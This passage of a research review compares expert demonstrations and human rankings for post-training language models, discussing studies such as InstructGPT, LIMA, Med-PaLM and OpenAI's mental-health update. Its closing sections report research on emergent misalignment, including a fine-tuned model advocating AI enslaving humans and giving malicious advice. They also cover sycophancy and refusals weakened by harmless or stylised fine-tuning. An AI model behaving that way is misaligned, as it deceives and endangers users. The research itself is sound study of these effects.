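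OpenAI cautions that doctors do not normally write chat-style answers. HealthBench also puts brief answers at a disadvantage because it emphasizes what an answer includes. The 2024 result nevertheless suggests that if a physician can improve a draft, correcting it may teach the model more per hour of physician time than writing an answer from scratch.

A harder test, HealthBench Professional, gave physicians unlimited time and internet access. Becker's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* gives these scores:

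| Who wrote the answers | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.2 | 36.1 |

OpenAI built the test and ran its own models on it. But The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that about a third of the examples came from doctors looking for the models' weaknesses, which would tend to lower the models' scores.

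Even taken at face value, the table's scores don't support the same choice for every developer. Imitating these physicians would probably lower the best system's average score and raise the worst system's. Running GPT-5.4 in the clinicians' version of ChatGPT raised its score by 11 points, more than twice the lead it already had over the physicians.

OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* also compared physicians with a newer model, this time without a rubric. Physicians again wrote answers with unlimited time and the internet but no AI, and a separate panel of physicians compared them with the model's answers. Patel, a physician who writes a newsletter on healthcare technology, reports that the panel rated GPT-5.5 higher for accuracy, clarity, completeness, following instructions and helping people make health decisions. Patel finds the claim suspicious and points to research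 in which language models usually failed at differential diagnosis, which means narrowing down which illness a patient has. Patel doesn't think better explanations make up for that failure.

Evidence from other professions is older. In September 2025, OpenAI compared models with experts from 44 occupations on 220 work tasks. According to CoinGeek's *Frontier AI models rival industry experts work quality*, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or drew 47% of the time. Much stronger models have since appeared, so the figure is weak evidence of where experts still produce better work than models.

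These comparisons don't measure what a model would learn from the professionals' answers. A professional whose answers are worse than the model's on average may still know a fact that the model lacks. Comparing them task by task is therefore more useful, since it can show a developer which tasks to buy demonstrations for even after the model's average has passed the professionals'.

### When neither kind of data is reliable

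The case for moving money to comparisons assumes that people can judge answers they could not have written. Ye and colleagues tested what happens when annotators are bad at both writing demonstrations and judging answers. In most of their experiments, a small language model wrote demonstrations for a larger model and then judged the larger model's answers to problems in mathematics, database queries and safe instruction-following. Because the mathematics and database problems had known answers, the researchers could measure how much harm the poor annotation did.

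SFT worked fairly well despite flawed demonstrations. The larger model outperformed the demonstrations it was trained on, although it remained far behind a copy trained on correct ones. Several rounds of DPO on the small model's judgements then added little or nothing, and sometimes made the larger model worse. DPO worked when the researchers replaced the unreliable judge with one that had access to the correct answers, even on a model that had learned from bad demonstrations.

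Ye and colleagues found a better use for the unreliable comparisons, which they call iterative label refinement:

1. Divide the demonstrations into two halves and train a separate model on each.
2. Have each model answer the prompts in the half it has not seen.
3. Ask the annotator to compare each new answer with the original demonstration.
4. Replace the demonstration if the annotator prefers the new answer, changing at most 15% of the dataset in a round.
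5. Train a new model on the revised dataset, starting again from the base model.

Suppose one annotator wrote in answer C that summer happens because the Earth moves closer to the Sun. A model trained on that demonstration may repeat the error. A model trained on the other half of the demonstrations is more likely to give the correct answer A, and an annotator who compares the two may recognise which is right. The demonstrations improve if annotators choose the better answer more than half the time. Annotators who believe answer C would instead replace correct demonstrations with it.

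The method beat DPO in all four settings with simulated annotators. Retraining from the base model avoids the strong penalty that keeps DPO from correcting mistakes learned in SFT. The comparisons were still necessary, since replacing demonstrations with the model's answers without having annotators compare them worsened the results.

Ye and colleagues then repeated the test with people who had one to two minutes to write an answer and at most a minute to compare two answers. One participant had explained "random forest", a machine-learning method, as a kind of natural forest, and another preferred the model's correct explanation, which replaced it. Over two rounds of 1,000 comparisons each, refinement improved the model faster than DPO. The participants seem to have compared answers more reliably than they wrote them, so this test was milder than the simulations.

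The experiments used only DPO, and bad judgements might do less harm with a separate reward model. But the result gives developers another use for comparisons, which is repairing their demonstrations.

### Learning a reward from demonstrations

Demonstrations can also help to train the reward model itself. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from an expert's behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. For a language model, one version assumes that annotators write answers as though they were the ideal policy under penalised training. The log-probability of a demonstrated answer y is then

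log π(y | x) = log π_ref(y | x) + r(x, y) / β − log Z(x)

where r is the unknown reward, and β and Z(x) are the penalty strength and the normalising sum from before. Training looks for the reward that makes the demonstrations most probable. Since raising every score equally changes nothing, the method has to score demonstrated answers above the other answers that the policy would give. Each demonstration therefore works rather like a comparison that the annotator's answer wins.

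This does not remove the weakness of demonstrations. If the reward model can assign any scores, its best fit makes the ideal policy copy the annotators' proportions exactly, which is also the target of SFT. Suppose the reference model gives the three answers about summer equally often and annotators write A, B and C 60%, 20% and 20% of the time. At β = 1, A's score is 0.59 and both B and C score −0.51. The clearest explanation and the false one receive the same score because annotators wrote them equally often, so comparisons are needed to separate them.

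Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, therefore fit one reward model to both kinds of data by maximising

w × (fit to the demonstrations) + (fit to the comparisons)

The method measures how well the reward fits the demonstrations by their average log-probability under the policy that the reward produces, and w sets how much weight the demonstrations get. Training alternates between adjusting the policy to suit the current reward and adjusting the reward to fit the data better. When w is zero, the method reduces to ordinary RLHF's reward modelling and reinforcement learning.

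Li and colleagues report large improvements over existing methods, especially when one kind of data is scarce or poor. A developer with 500 expert comparisons and 10,000 expert answers would seem to benefit most, since the answers could help determine scores that the comparisons leave uncertain. But the method needs more computation, and a large w would make the reward reflect mistakes in the annotators' written answers.

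A simpler approach is to assume that the expert's answer is better than the model's own and use the pair as a ranking. Jiang and colleagues describe projects that use this approach to teach step-by-step reasoning. No one has to judge the pair, but the assumption becomes harder to defend as models surpass the experts who write the answers. The model may also learn to recognise human style instead of quality.

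### Generalisation and forgetting

The choice of training method can affect how well a model handles tasks that its training data didn't cover. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) compared SFT with reinforcement learning on problems with text rules and on visual tasks, including navigation. When the researchers changed the rules or the visual setting, models trained by reinforcement learning adapted better, while SFT models tended to apply the rules they had memorised. The models still needed SFT before reinforcement learning so that they would produce answers in a stable format.

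Later work attributes SFT's weaker generalization more to the data than to SFT itself. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) tries filtering the SFT examples to close the gap with reinforcement learning in models that handle images and text. It also notes that for fairly small models, SFT on a stronger model's answers has sometimes produced better reasoning than reinforcement learning.

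In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) studied forgetting, the loss of old abilities during training on new ones. They used reinforcement learning and SFT to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with the same prompts for both methods and dozens of settings. They then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. As reinforcement learning improved the new skill, scores on these benchmarks hardly changed. SFT could reach similar results on the new skill, but only with substantial forgetting, which was worst in mathematics.

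The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the trained model and the original, measured on the new task. It explained 71% of the variation in forgetting across the language-model experiments and 96% in a small image-recognition experiment. Reinforcement learning kept the divergence low because it trained the model on its own answers.

In the summer example, two equally accurate policies can differ in how far they diverge from the original model. Suppose the original model gives A, B and C 60%, 20% and 20% of the time, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer (A or B) and 0 for a false one (C). The nearest policy that is always right keeps A and B in their old proportions, at 75% and 25%. Its divergence from the original, measured on its own answers, is 0.22. SFT on demonstrations from an expert who always writes B would lead to a policy with a divergence of 1.61, about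 seven times as large.

The origin of the answers mattered more than the algorithm. In the image experiment, SFT on the correct labels closest to the original model's behaviour caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. SFT on the outputs of a model trained by reinforcement learning matched that model's results. Shenfeld and colleagues also found that a version of reinforcement learning that used only the model's own correct answers kept it close to the original. This supports the explanation based on the answers' origin over that of Lai and colleagues, who attribute the reduced forgetting to the use of wrong answers as negative examples. It is also a reason to have the model rewrite expert demonstrations in its own words before SFT.

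Staying close to existing behaviour also limits what reinforcement learning can find. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) tested a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on arithmetic puzzles written in unfamiliar symbols. Some puzzles asked for the result of a series of operations, and others gave the result and asked for the starting number. One set of demonstrations worked forwards through the operations, another worked backwards from the result, and a third used either method at random. After SFT on one set each, the three models all solved about 80% of the puzzles.

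The models' scores then diverged during reinforcement learning on longer puzzles. The model trained on only the forward method levelled off at about 60% and the one trained on only the backward method at about 50%, but the one trained on both passed 95% because it had learned which method suited which puzzle. Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new methods appear during reinforcement learning, and existing methods improved only when the training puzzles were harder than those in the demonstrations.

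If this result holds for larger models and real work, a developer should pay experts to demonstrate several ways of solving a problem. A test after SFT might not show the benefit of this variety, because all three models here scored similarly until the next stage.

These experiments provide less evidence about human rankings than their titles might suggest, because their rewards came from automatic checks of whether an answer or action succeeded, not from a reward model whose mistakes the policy could exploit. Annotators may also prefer one correct answer to another, so training on their rankings can move the policy further from its starting point than a correctness check would. Training with DPO on old comparisons also loses the benefit of learning from the model's latest answers.

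### What recent open recipes use

Developers of open models now seldom choose only between human demonstrations and human rankings. In a survey of studies from 2023 to 2025 that applied post-training to particular tasks, Jiang and colleagues found more projects combining SFT with reinforcement learning, and a shift from labels bought through commercial models' interfaces to data generated by open-weight models. Among general-purpose recipes, Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 use many machine-written answers for SFT, while Nemotron 3 Nano still draws partly on human comparisons. Developers disclose too little to calculate how much of the data overall comes from people.

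Several combined methods in the survey use demonstrations only where the model needs them. One alternates reinforcement learning with SFT on the hardest questions. Another switches to demonstrations when the model's success rate drops below a threshold. A third provides the first part of a correct answer, trains the model to imitate it, and applies reinforcement learning to the rest, which the model writes itself. Researchers developed these methods mainly for reasoning problems, but the same approach could save expert time elsewhere. For example, a cardiologist could write answers only for cases the model repeatedly gets wrong and rank its answers to the others.

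The evidence supports these rough starting points, which a developer should test again as the model improves:

| Situation | Where to spend first | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Budget below about 1,000 examples | Demonstrations | Raghavendra and colleagues |
| Larger budget, but the model lacks the required format | Up to 10% on demonstrations, then mostly comparisons | Raghavendra and colleagues |
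| The model's answers rival the annotators' | Comparisons | Meta; Nakano and colleagues |
| The model fails on particular prompts that experts can answer | Demonstrations for those prompts | Methods in Jiang and colleagues' survey |
| Demonstrations contain many errors and comparisons are only somewhat reliable | Comparisons used to replace bad demonstrations | Ye and colleagues |
| Software can check the answers | Demonstrations of several methods, then harder problems for reinforcement learning | Krishnamurthy and colleagues |

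## Measuring how far expert data shifts behaviour

Training on expert data usually changes a model's behaviour, but training on ordinary answers would change it too. Suppose a hospital pays cardiologists to answer 2,000 prompts, trains a model on the answers and finds that its medical advice has improved. The model may have learned some cardiology, or it may have learned only to write complete, cautious answers, which medical students could have taught it for much less money.

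### A test that isolates expertise

To separate these explanations, a developer can train several copies of one model and change only who wrote the answers:

1. Collect answers to the same prompts from experts, from non-experts and from a strong model. Keep the three sets equal in size, and give all the writers the same guidelines, time and reference tools.
2. Train a separate copy of the same starting model on each set, with the same settings.
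3. Have every copy answer new prompts.
4. Ask experts who wrote none of the training data to compare the answers without knowing which copy produced them.
5. Check every copy for side effects on unrelated tasks, including requests it should refuse.

Comparing the expert-trained model only with the starting model would attribute to the experts any change that training on other competent answers would also have produced. Judges who also wrote the training data might favour answers that resemble their own.

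If judges would prefer the copy of the model trained on expert data 55% of the time, the developer needs about 780 comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Two copies trained on identical data also differ by chance, so the developer should repeat the training.

A model's loss on demonstrations can't replace people's ratings of its answers. Ouyang and colleagues found that after one pass through the InstructGPT demonstrations, their SFT models began to overfit and predicted new demonstrations less well. Further passes still improved people's ratings, and the researchers trained for 16 in total.

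A preference vote also combines several kinds of change. A change of style affects length, tone and layout. A gain in reliability means the model more often does something it could already do, so the starting model should sometimes succeed if sampled many times. New knowledge appears as correct answers to questions the starting model almost never gets right. A change of values affects the positions the model takes and the requests it refuses.

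### InstructGPT's results

OpenAI's 2022 tests of InstructGPT met several of these conditions. The researchers used prompts from customers whose data they had not trained on, checked the results with new annotators, and looked for side effects. The results are now mainly of historical interest because InstructGPT was built on GPT-3, which is far weaker than current base models.

Annotators preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. When both models had 175 billion, InstructGPT won by a wide margin:

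| Compared with | How often annotators preferred InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% (± 3) |
| GPT-3 with worked examples in the prompt | 71% (± 4) |
| GPT-3 after SFT on the demonstrations | 73% (± 2) |
| GPT-3 after training on FLAN | 78% (± 4) |
| GPT-3 after training on T0 | 79% (± 4) |

Demonstrations and rankings both contributed. The SFT model did better than GPT-3 with worked examples, and reinforcement learning improved on the SFT model. If the preferences followed the Bradley–Terry model, the first and third rows would imply that the SFT model beat GPT-3 about 67% of the time, so reinforcement learning added somewhat more than SFT had. This estimate is rough, since the same arithmetic would put GPT-3 with worked examples slightly ahead of the SFT model, contradicting the order the researchers found.

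For comparison, Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of FLAN and T0, two collections of public language tasks with instructions attached. Both models did worse than the SFT model, which was trained on fewer than 13,000 examples. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this largely to the tasks. Classification and question answering, which are easy to score automatically, made up only about 18% of what customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. The result supports collecting prompts that resemble real use, but it doesn't show that better writers would have helped.

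The annotators who had supplied the training data also did most of the judging, so the model might simply have learned their tastes. To check this, OpenAI hired other annotators from the same vendors. These annotators had produced no training data and had not taken the screening test, but they preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the training annotators. The researchers also divided the training annotators into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models correctly predicted the choices of people in their training groups 72.4% of the time and those of people in the remaining group 69.6% of the time, so they had learned little that was specific to individual annotators.

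On tasks where the answer should use only a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language, but this advantage disappeared without that request. When the prompt asked for toxic language, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. It did no better on two tests of social bias. This pattern suggests that training made the model follow instructions more reliably without instilling firm values.

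The model also followed instructions in other languages, although more than 96% of the training data was in English. It was probably applying abilities from pretraining.

Reinforcement learning also lowered scores on public tests of reading comprehension, commonsense sentence completion and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues reduced these drops by mixing pretraining text into the reinforcement learning, with little effect on annotators' preferences. The largest model still trailed GPT-3 on translation and on two reading tests.

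### Eighty answers and a set of values

A year earlier, Solaiman and Dennison tried to change GPT-3's values with only 80 answers (*Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, 2021). They chose eight sensitive topics and wrote down the position the model should take on each. On human characteristics, for example, it should oppose unhealthy standards of beauty and treat attractiveness as subjective.

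The researchers then wrote 80 questions, and a professional writer answered them in 40 to 340 words each. Seventy questions covered broad subjects such as history and technology. The other ten addressed topics where the model had done badly, including "What makes a person beautiful?" For these, they gave the writer an outline of the answer.

The control models were other copies of GPT-3, trained on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia that matched the written answers in length. All the models then answered new questions on the sensitive topics. Three raters from Surge AI scored each answer from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the intended position, without knowing which model had written it.

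The models trained on the 80 answers matched the intended positions better than both the original and the control models, and the largest model improved most. Their automatic toxicity scores also fell the most. The largest control model scored between them and the original, so good prose alone accounted for part of the reduction. On most tests of general ability, the largest trained model stayed within one percentage point of GPT-3.

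Solaiman and Dennison also had the models complete prompts about gender, religion and race, then looked for the most common descriptive words. Training removed many slurs but had the side effect of replacing some of them with new stereotypes. The largest trained model's top word for Jewish people was about intelligence, and smaller trained models still associated Muslims with terrorism.

This is good evidence that a few dozen answers can shift a model's stated values. The control doesn't isolate the effect of the professional writer's skill, because the book passages were not answers to questions and did not express the chosen positions. An amateur working from the same outlines might have shifted the model just as far.

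### A thousand curated examples

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) applied the same idea to a general assistant, training a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 examples without rankings or reinforcement learning. They took 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for fiction, wrote 200 themselves, and adapted 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. The prompts covered many subjects, and the answers kept to a consistent, helpful style.

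Crowdworkers compared LIMA's answers to 300 new prompts with those of other assistants. They judged LIMA at least as good as GPT-4 on 43% of prompts, Anthropic's Claude on 46%, Google's Bard on 58% and OpenAI's DaVinci003, which had gone through RLHF, on 65%. These figures include ties, so they overstate how often LIMA won. The systems compared also started from different base models.

The comparison with Alpaca is fairer because Zhou and colleagues trained the same LLaMA model on Alpaca's 52,000 machine-generated examples. Crowdworkers tended to prefer LIMA, which was trained on 1,000 examples that people had chosen carefully. However, Alpaca's examples came from the models of early 2023, and the two sets also had different prompts.

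In smaller experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model, Zhou and colleagues varied the training data and had GPT-3.5 grade the answers for helpfulness on a six-point scale. Training on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange examples instead of 2,000 unfiltered ones raised the average grade by half a point. Making the filtered dataset up to 16 times larger brought no improvement. They describe the filtering as a test of quality, but it also removed very short answers, answers in the first person and references to other posts, so some of the gain may reflect style.

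The 1,000 examples contained no follow-up questions, and the model failed on 15 of 42 turns in ten test conversations. After the researchers added 30 example conversations and retrained the model, it failed on one of 46 turns, and the proportion of excellent replies rose from 45% to 76%. The model had already handled many turns without such examples, so the 30 conversations probably made an existing ability more reliable.

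Values were harder to teach with so few examples. Thirteen of the 1,000 training examples showed the model how to refuse all or part of a harmful request. After training, it responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It tended to respond unsafely when the intent was implicit. When one user described a plan to drug a neighbour's dog, the model recommended a medicine and began to explain how to give it.

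LIMA's examples came from upvoted forum posts and from the researchers, and crowdworkers judged the model's responses. The experiment therefore supports selecting examples carefully, but it does not show what credentialed experts would add.

### Forty examples from clinicians

For Google's Med-PaLM, five clinicians from the United States and Britain wrote example answers to questions from the public, according to the project's preprint, *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (2022). The clinicians discarded questions for which they felt they could not write an ideal answer, which left 40 examples.

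The researchers started from Flan-PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model already trained to follow instructions. They left its parameters unchanged and used the examples to learn a short numerical prefix that the software adds to every prompt.

The published account, by Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models encode clinical knowledge*, comes closer than LIMA to a sound test. One panel of clinicians answered 140 new questions, and a different panel of nine rated those answers alongside the two models' answers without knowing the source. Five people without medical training rated helpfulness:

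| Share of answers that | Flan-PaLM | Med-PaLM | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with scientific consensus | 61.9% | 92.6% | 92.9% |
| Could lead to harm | 29.7% | 5.9% | 5.7% |
| Omitted important information | 47.6% | 15.3% | 11.1% |
| Contained incorrect or inappropriate content | 16.1% | 18.7% | 1.4% |
| Seemed helpful to lay raters | 60.6% | 80.3% | 91.1% |

Forty examples cannot contain the answers to 140 unrelated medical questions, so most of the improvement must have come from what Flan-PaLM had already learned. Singhal and colleagues suggest that Med-PaLM's answers were more detailed, so they left out less but had more room for mistakes. The rise in incorrect content is small enough to be due to chance, but the examples did not bring the model's accuracy close to that of the clinicians.

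A single clinician rated each answer, so the individual figures depend partly on who rated which answers. More importantly, the researchers did not train another copy on 40 answers by medical students or careful crowdworkers. If Flan-PaLM's main fault was brevity, such answers might also have corrected much of it.

### Existing abilities and new ones

Zhou and colleagues explained LIMA's results with the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which format to use when responding to people. OpenAI had earlier made a similar claim, that post-training "unlocks" abilities. If the hypothesis is right, a developer needs few demonstrations, and experts matter mostly for showing the model what a good answer looks like.

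*LIMA* and Med-PaLM support this for general advice and consumer health questions. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) tested tasks that need more reasoning, such as mathematics and questions that require several linked facts. The researchers trained models of several families and sizes on increasing numbers of examples, then analysed their errors. Improvements in format and style levelled off after about 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts. Reasoning kept improving with more data, and scores followed a power law:

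performance ∝ D^(1/b)

where D is the number of examples and b is a constant for the task and model. If b were 10, ten times as many examples would raise the score by about 26%. The researchers also report that post-training helped models to take in facts from after the end of their pretraining data.

These findings are compatible with *LIMA*'s plateau. GPT-3.5 graded general helpfulness in that study, and such grades may stop rising once the answers are well organised, whereas a mathematics score keeps rising as long as the model solves more problems. A developer who measures only preferences could therefore conclude too early that more demonstrations are useless.

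People disagree partly because terms such as "knowledge" and "capabilities" had no precise meaning in the original claim, as *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) points out. Critics, including Lambert, took the claim to mean that performance should level off with very little training, and showed that on many tasks it does not.

The 2026 paper instead measures the length of the program needed to make a model reach a given score on a task. The program can include whatever adapts the model, such as instructions or examples. The researchers compared untrained, pretrained and post-trained versions of two open models, SmolLM3 and Olmo 3. After post-training, the models could reach the same strong performance as before with far shorter programs.

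On this definition, the base model can already perform well, but getting it to do so may take a lot of additional information. That supports the idea that post-training brings out existing abilities, though it may need many examples to do so. It doesn't settle whether the same is true of facts absent from pretraining. Gekhman and colleagues found that a model learned such facts slowly and lost some accuracy on what it already knew.

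### OpenAI's work with mental-health clinicians

The largest recent project with published figures concerns ChatGPT's responses to people in distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors took part. Some wrote ideal responses, while others analysed or rated the model's answers or gave general guidance. OpenAI also wrote detailed guides to the behaviour it wanted and used them to train the model and track its performance. For example, the model should not affirm delusions and should encourage contact with other people.

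OpenAI put the new version of GPT-5 into use on 3 October 2025, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The company then reported three kinds of measurement:

| Type of conversation | Fall in undesired answers, rated by clinicians | Answers that met OpenAI's standard, rated by software | Estimated fall in faulty answers in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar conditions | 39% (677 rated) | 27% before, 92% after | 65% |
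| Self-harm and suicide | 52% (630 rated) | 77% before, 91% after | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 42% (507 rated) | 50% before, 97% after | About 80% |

The columns use different baselines. The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, an older model, while the software compared it with the previous GPT-5. For psychosis and mania, the software's figures amount to an 89% fall in faulty answers, more than twice the clinicians' figure. This gap makes the clinicians' figures poor confirmation of the software's, but it doesn't prove that the software graded too leniently, because the earlier models differed and the conversations may have too.

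All three kinds of measurement favour the new model, and the clinicians' ratings are the best evidence that it improved. But OpenAI chose the standard, trained the model to meet it, selected the test conversations and published the results. It selected conversations for their difficulty, so the compliance rates do not describe ordinary use. The clinicians agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of answers, so there is considerable room for dispute about what counts as a good response.

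Comparing GPT-5 with GPT-4o can't show how much the clinicians' written responses contributed, because the models differ in many other ways and the clinicians influenced the standard for judging answers as well as the training data. OpenAI has not said whether the people who rated answers had also written some. Around the same time, it began sending sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, expanded access to crisis hotlines and added reminders to take breaks. To isolate the effect of the clinicians' demonstrations, OpenAI would need to start from the same model and train another copy on responses that non-clinicians had written from the same guides.

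### Training on authors' books

Fiction is a different case, because the expert data consists of finished books instead of answers written for training. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty et al., 2025), a preregistered study, compared language models with writers trained in Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes. Writers and models received detailed specifications for a passage of literary fiction or nonfiction in the style of a known author, but chose the words, syntax, voice and narrative framing themselves. MFA-trained readers and college-educated general readers compared the passages blind.

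The MFA-trained readers preferred the human writers' passages to those from a model given only a prompt. After the researchers fine-tuned a model on an author's books, they preferred its passages to the human writers'.

The judges' training makes this a demanding test of style, and the reversal shows that fine-tuning changed something expert readers care about. It does not show that the model could plan a novel, since the specifications supplied much of the content. The improvement also may not have come from the authors' distinction as writers, because any large body of published prose might have removed some of a chatbot's usual mannerisms. To test this, the researchers would need to train another copy of the model on the same number of pages by competent but unremarkable writers.

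### Human and machine answers to the same prompts

Machine-written demonstrations are now cheap enough that developers should treat them as the standard alternative to paying people. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) compared the two using Dolly, a public dataset of about 15,000 prompts with human-written answers. They had language models answer the same prompts, then trained separate copies of two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, on the human answers, on answers from one model, or on a mixture of answers from four models.

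The machine answers were about three times as long as the human ones and used less varied wording. Differences in meaning were much smaller. Human text was the hardest for Llama to predict, and the copies of Llama trained on it moved furthest from the original model's writing style. Mixing answers from several models preserved more variety than using one model's answers, but less than using human data.

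Training on human data also reduced the models' bias toward their own writing when they chose between news summaries. On a scale where 0 means no bias, the original 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.26. It scored between 0.16 and 0.19 after training on machine answers, and −0.01 after training on human answers. The larger model's score fell from 0.24 to 0.06 after training on human data. A developer who uses a model to grade other models' answers might therefore have a reason to train it on human writing, even where machine writing reads better.

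Schaffelder and Gatt asked the trained models harmful questions, some of them combined with jailbreaks, and rated the quality of the answers separately from their harm. Training on either human or machine answers weakened the model's safeguards. The copies trained on human answers also tended to write worse responses, while those trained on machine answers kept their quality, which made them potentially more dangerous in this setting.

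That advantage may be smaller than it looks, because the 70-billion-parameter Llama model judged quality. In the news-summary test, the same model strongly preferred machine-written text to human-written summaries. The researchers acknowledge that human ratings would strengthen their conclusions. They also did not sort Dolly's writers by expertise, so the comparison concerns human answers in general.

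Machine-written data also helps when human answers omit the reasoning. Kessler, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models*, note that real-world datasets often lack worked steps, which a stronger model can supply. They also cite earlier research in which a small model learned more efficiently from new machine-written questions, based on those it had answered wrongly, than from the original dataset.

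Their own experiments covered four mathematics and logic datasets. The stronger model wrote new examples in rounds, basing them on questions where the small model seemed least certain. For the same number of examples, this produced better models than writing the whole dataset in advance. So in a fair test of expert data, if experts write for a model's known weaknesses, the machine-written control should target those weaknesses too. Otherwise, the expert data may do better only because the experts had better prompts.

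In 2023, LIMA's examples beat Alpaca's. Models have improved so much since then that the examples they write have probably become more competitive with human-written ones.

### Effects outside the training subject

Training can also change behaviour that the training data doesn't cover. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on requests for programming help paired with insecure code that came with no warning about its flaws. The resulting model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also sometimes gave malicious advice or argued that AI should enslave humans in response to questions unrelated to programming.

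As a control, the researchers changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. Training on this version did not have the same effect, so the flawed code alone was not enough to cause it. One explanation is that the model learned what kind of assistant would secretly give a user bad code, and then behaved like that assistant elsewhere.

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced similar effects by training models on bad medical advice and risky financial advice. A set of expert demonstrations with confident but dangerous medical errors might therefore do harm beyond medicine. However, the datasets were full of bad answers, so the results don't show how much damage a few honest mistakes would cause.

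Whether a method repairs a misaligned model can depend on the type of misalignment. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tested methods that train a model to respond alike to different versions of a prompt. Two of the methods each reduced broad misalignment in 19 of 20 runs, but one of those methods reduced sycophancy in only 2 of 20 runs on sycophantic models.

Harmless data can also weaken a model's refusals. Schaffelder and Gatt found this effect after training on ordinary answers to ordinary questions. *When Style Breaks Safety* (2025) fine-tuned a Llama model on instructions with a particular style, such as requests for lists. Harmful requests then succeeded more often, especially when they used the style from training. A hospital that trains a model on well-formatted cardiology answers should therefore test whether the model refuses harmful requests outside cardiology,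 including requests in the same format as its training prompts.

### How much of the change comes from expertise

The main studies support different kinds of change, and their controls rule out different explanations:

| Study | Source of the data | Closest control | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Screened generalists | Public language tasks | Reliability |
| PALMS | A professional writer following researchers' positions | Passages from books and Wikipedia | Values |
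| LIMA | Forum users and researchers | 52,000 machine-generated examples | Style and reliability |
| Med-PaLM | Clinicians | The same model without their examples | Reliability, mainly completeness |
| ChatGPT's mental-health update | Clinicians and OpenAI staff | Earlier models | Values and reliability |
| Models trained on authors' books | Published authors | Models working from prompts | Style |
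| Llama trained on Dolly | People writing general answers | Machine answers to the same prompts | Style and fairness as a judge |

None of these studies isolates the effect of the annotators' expertise. An experiment that did so would be fairly cheap for preference data, because MultiPref already contains experts' and crowdworkers' judgements of the same answers. A developer could train one reward model on the experts' labels and another on the crowdworkers', use each to train a copy of the same policy, and have a new panel of experts compare the results. For demonstrations, the developer would first have to pay non-experts to answer the experts' prompts.
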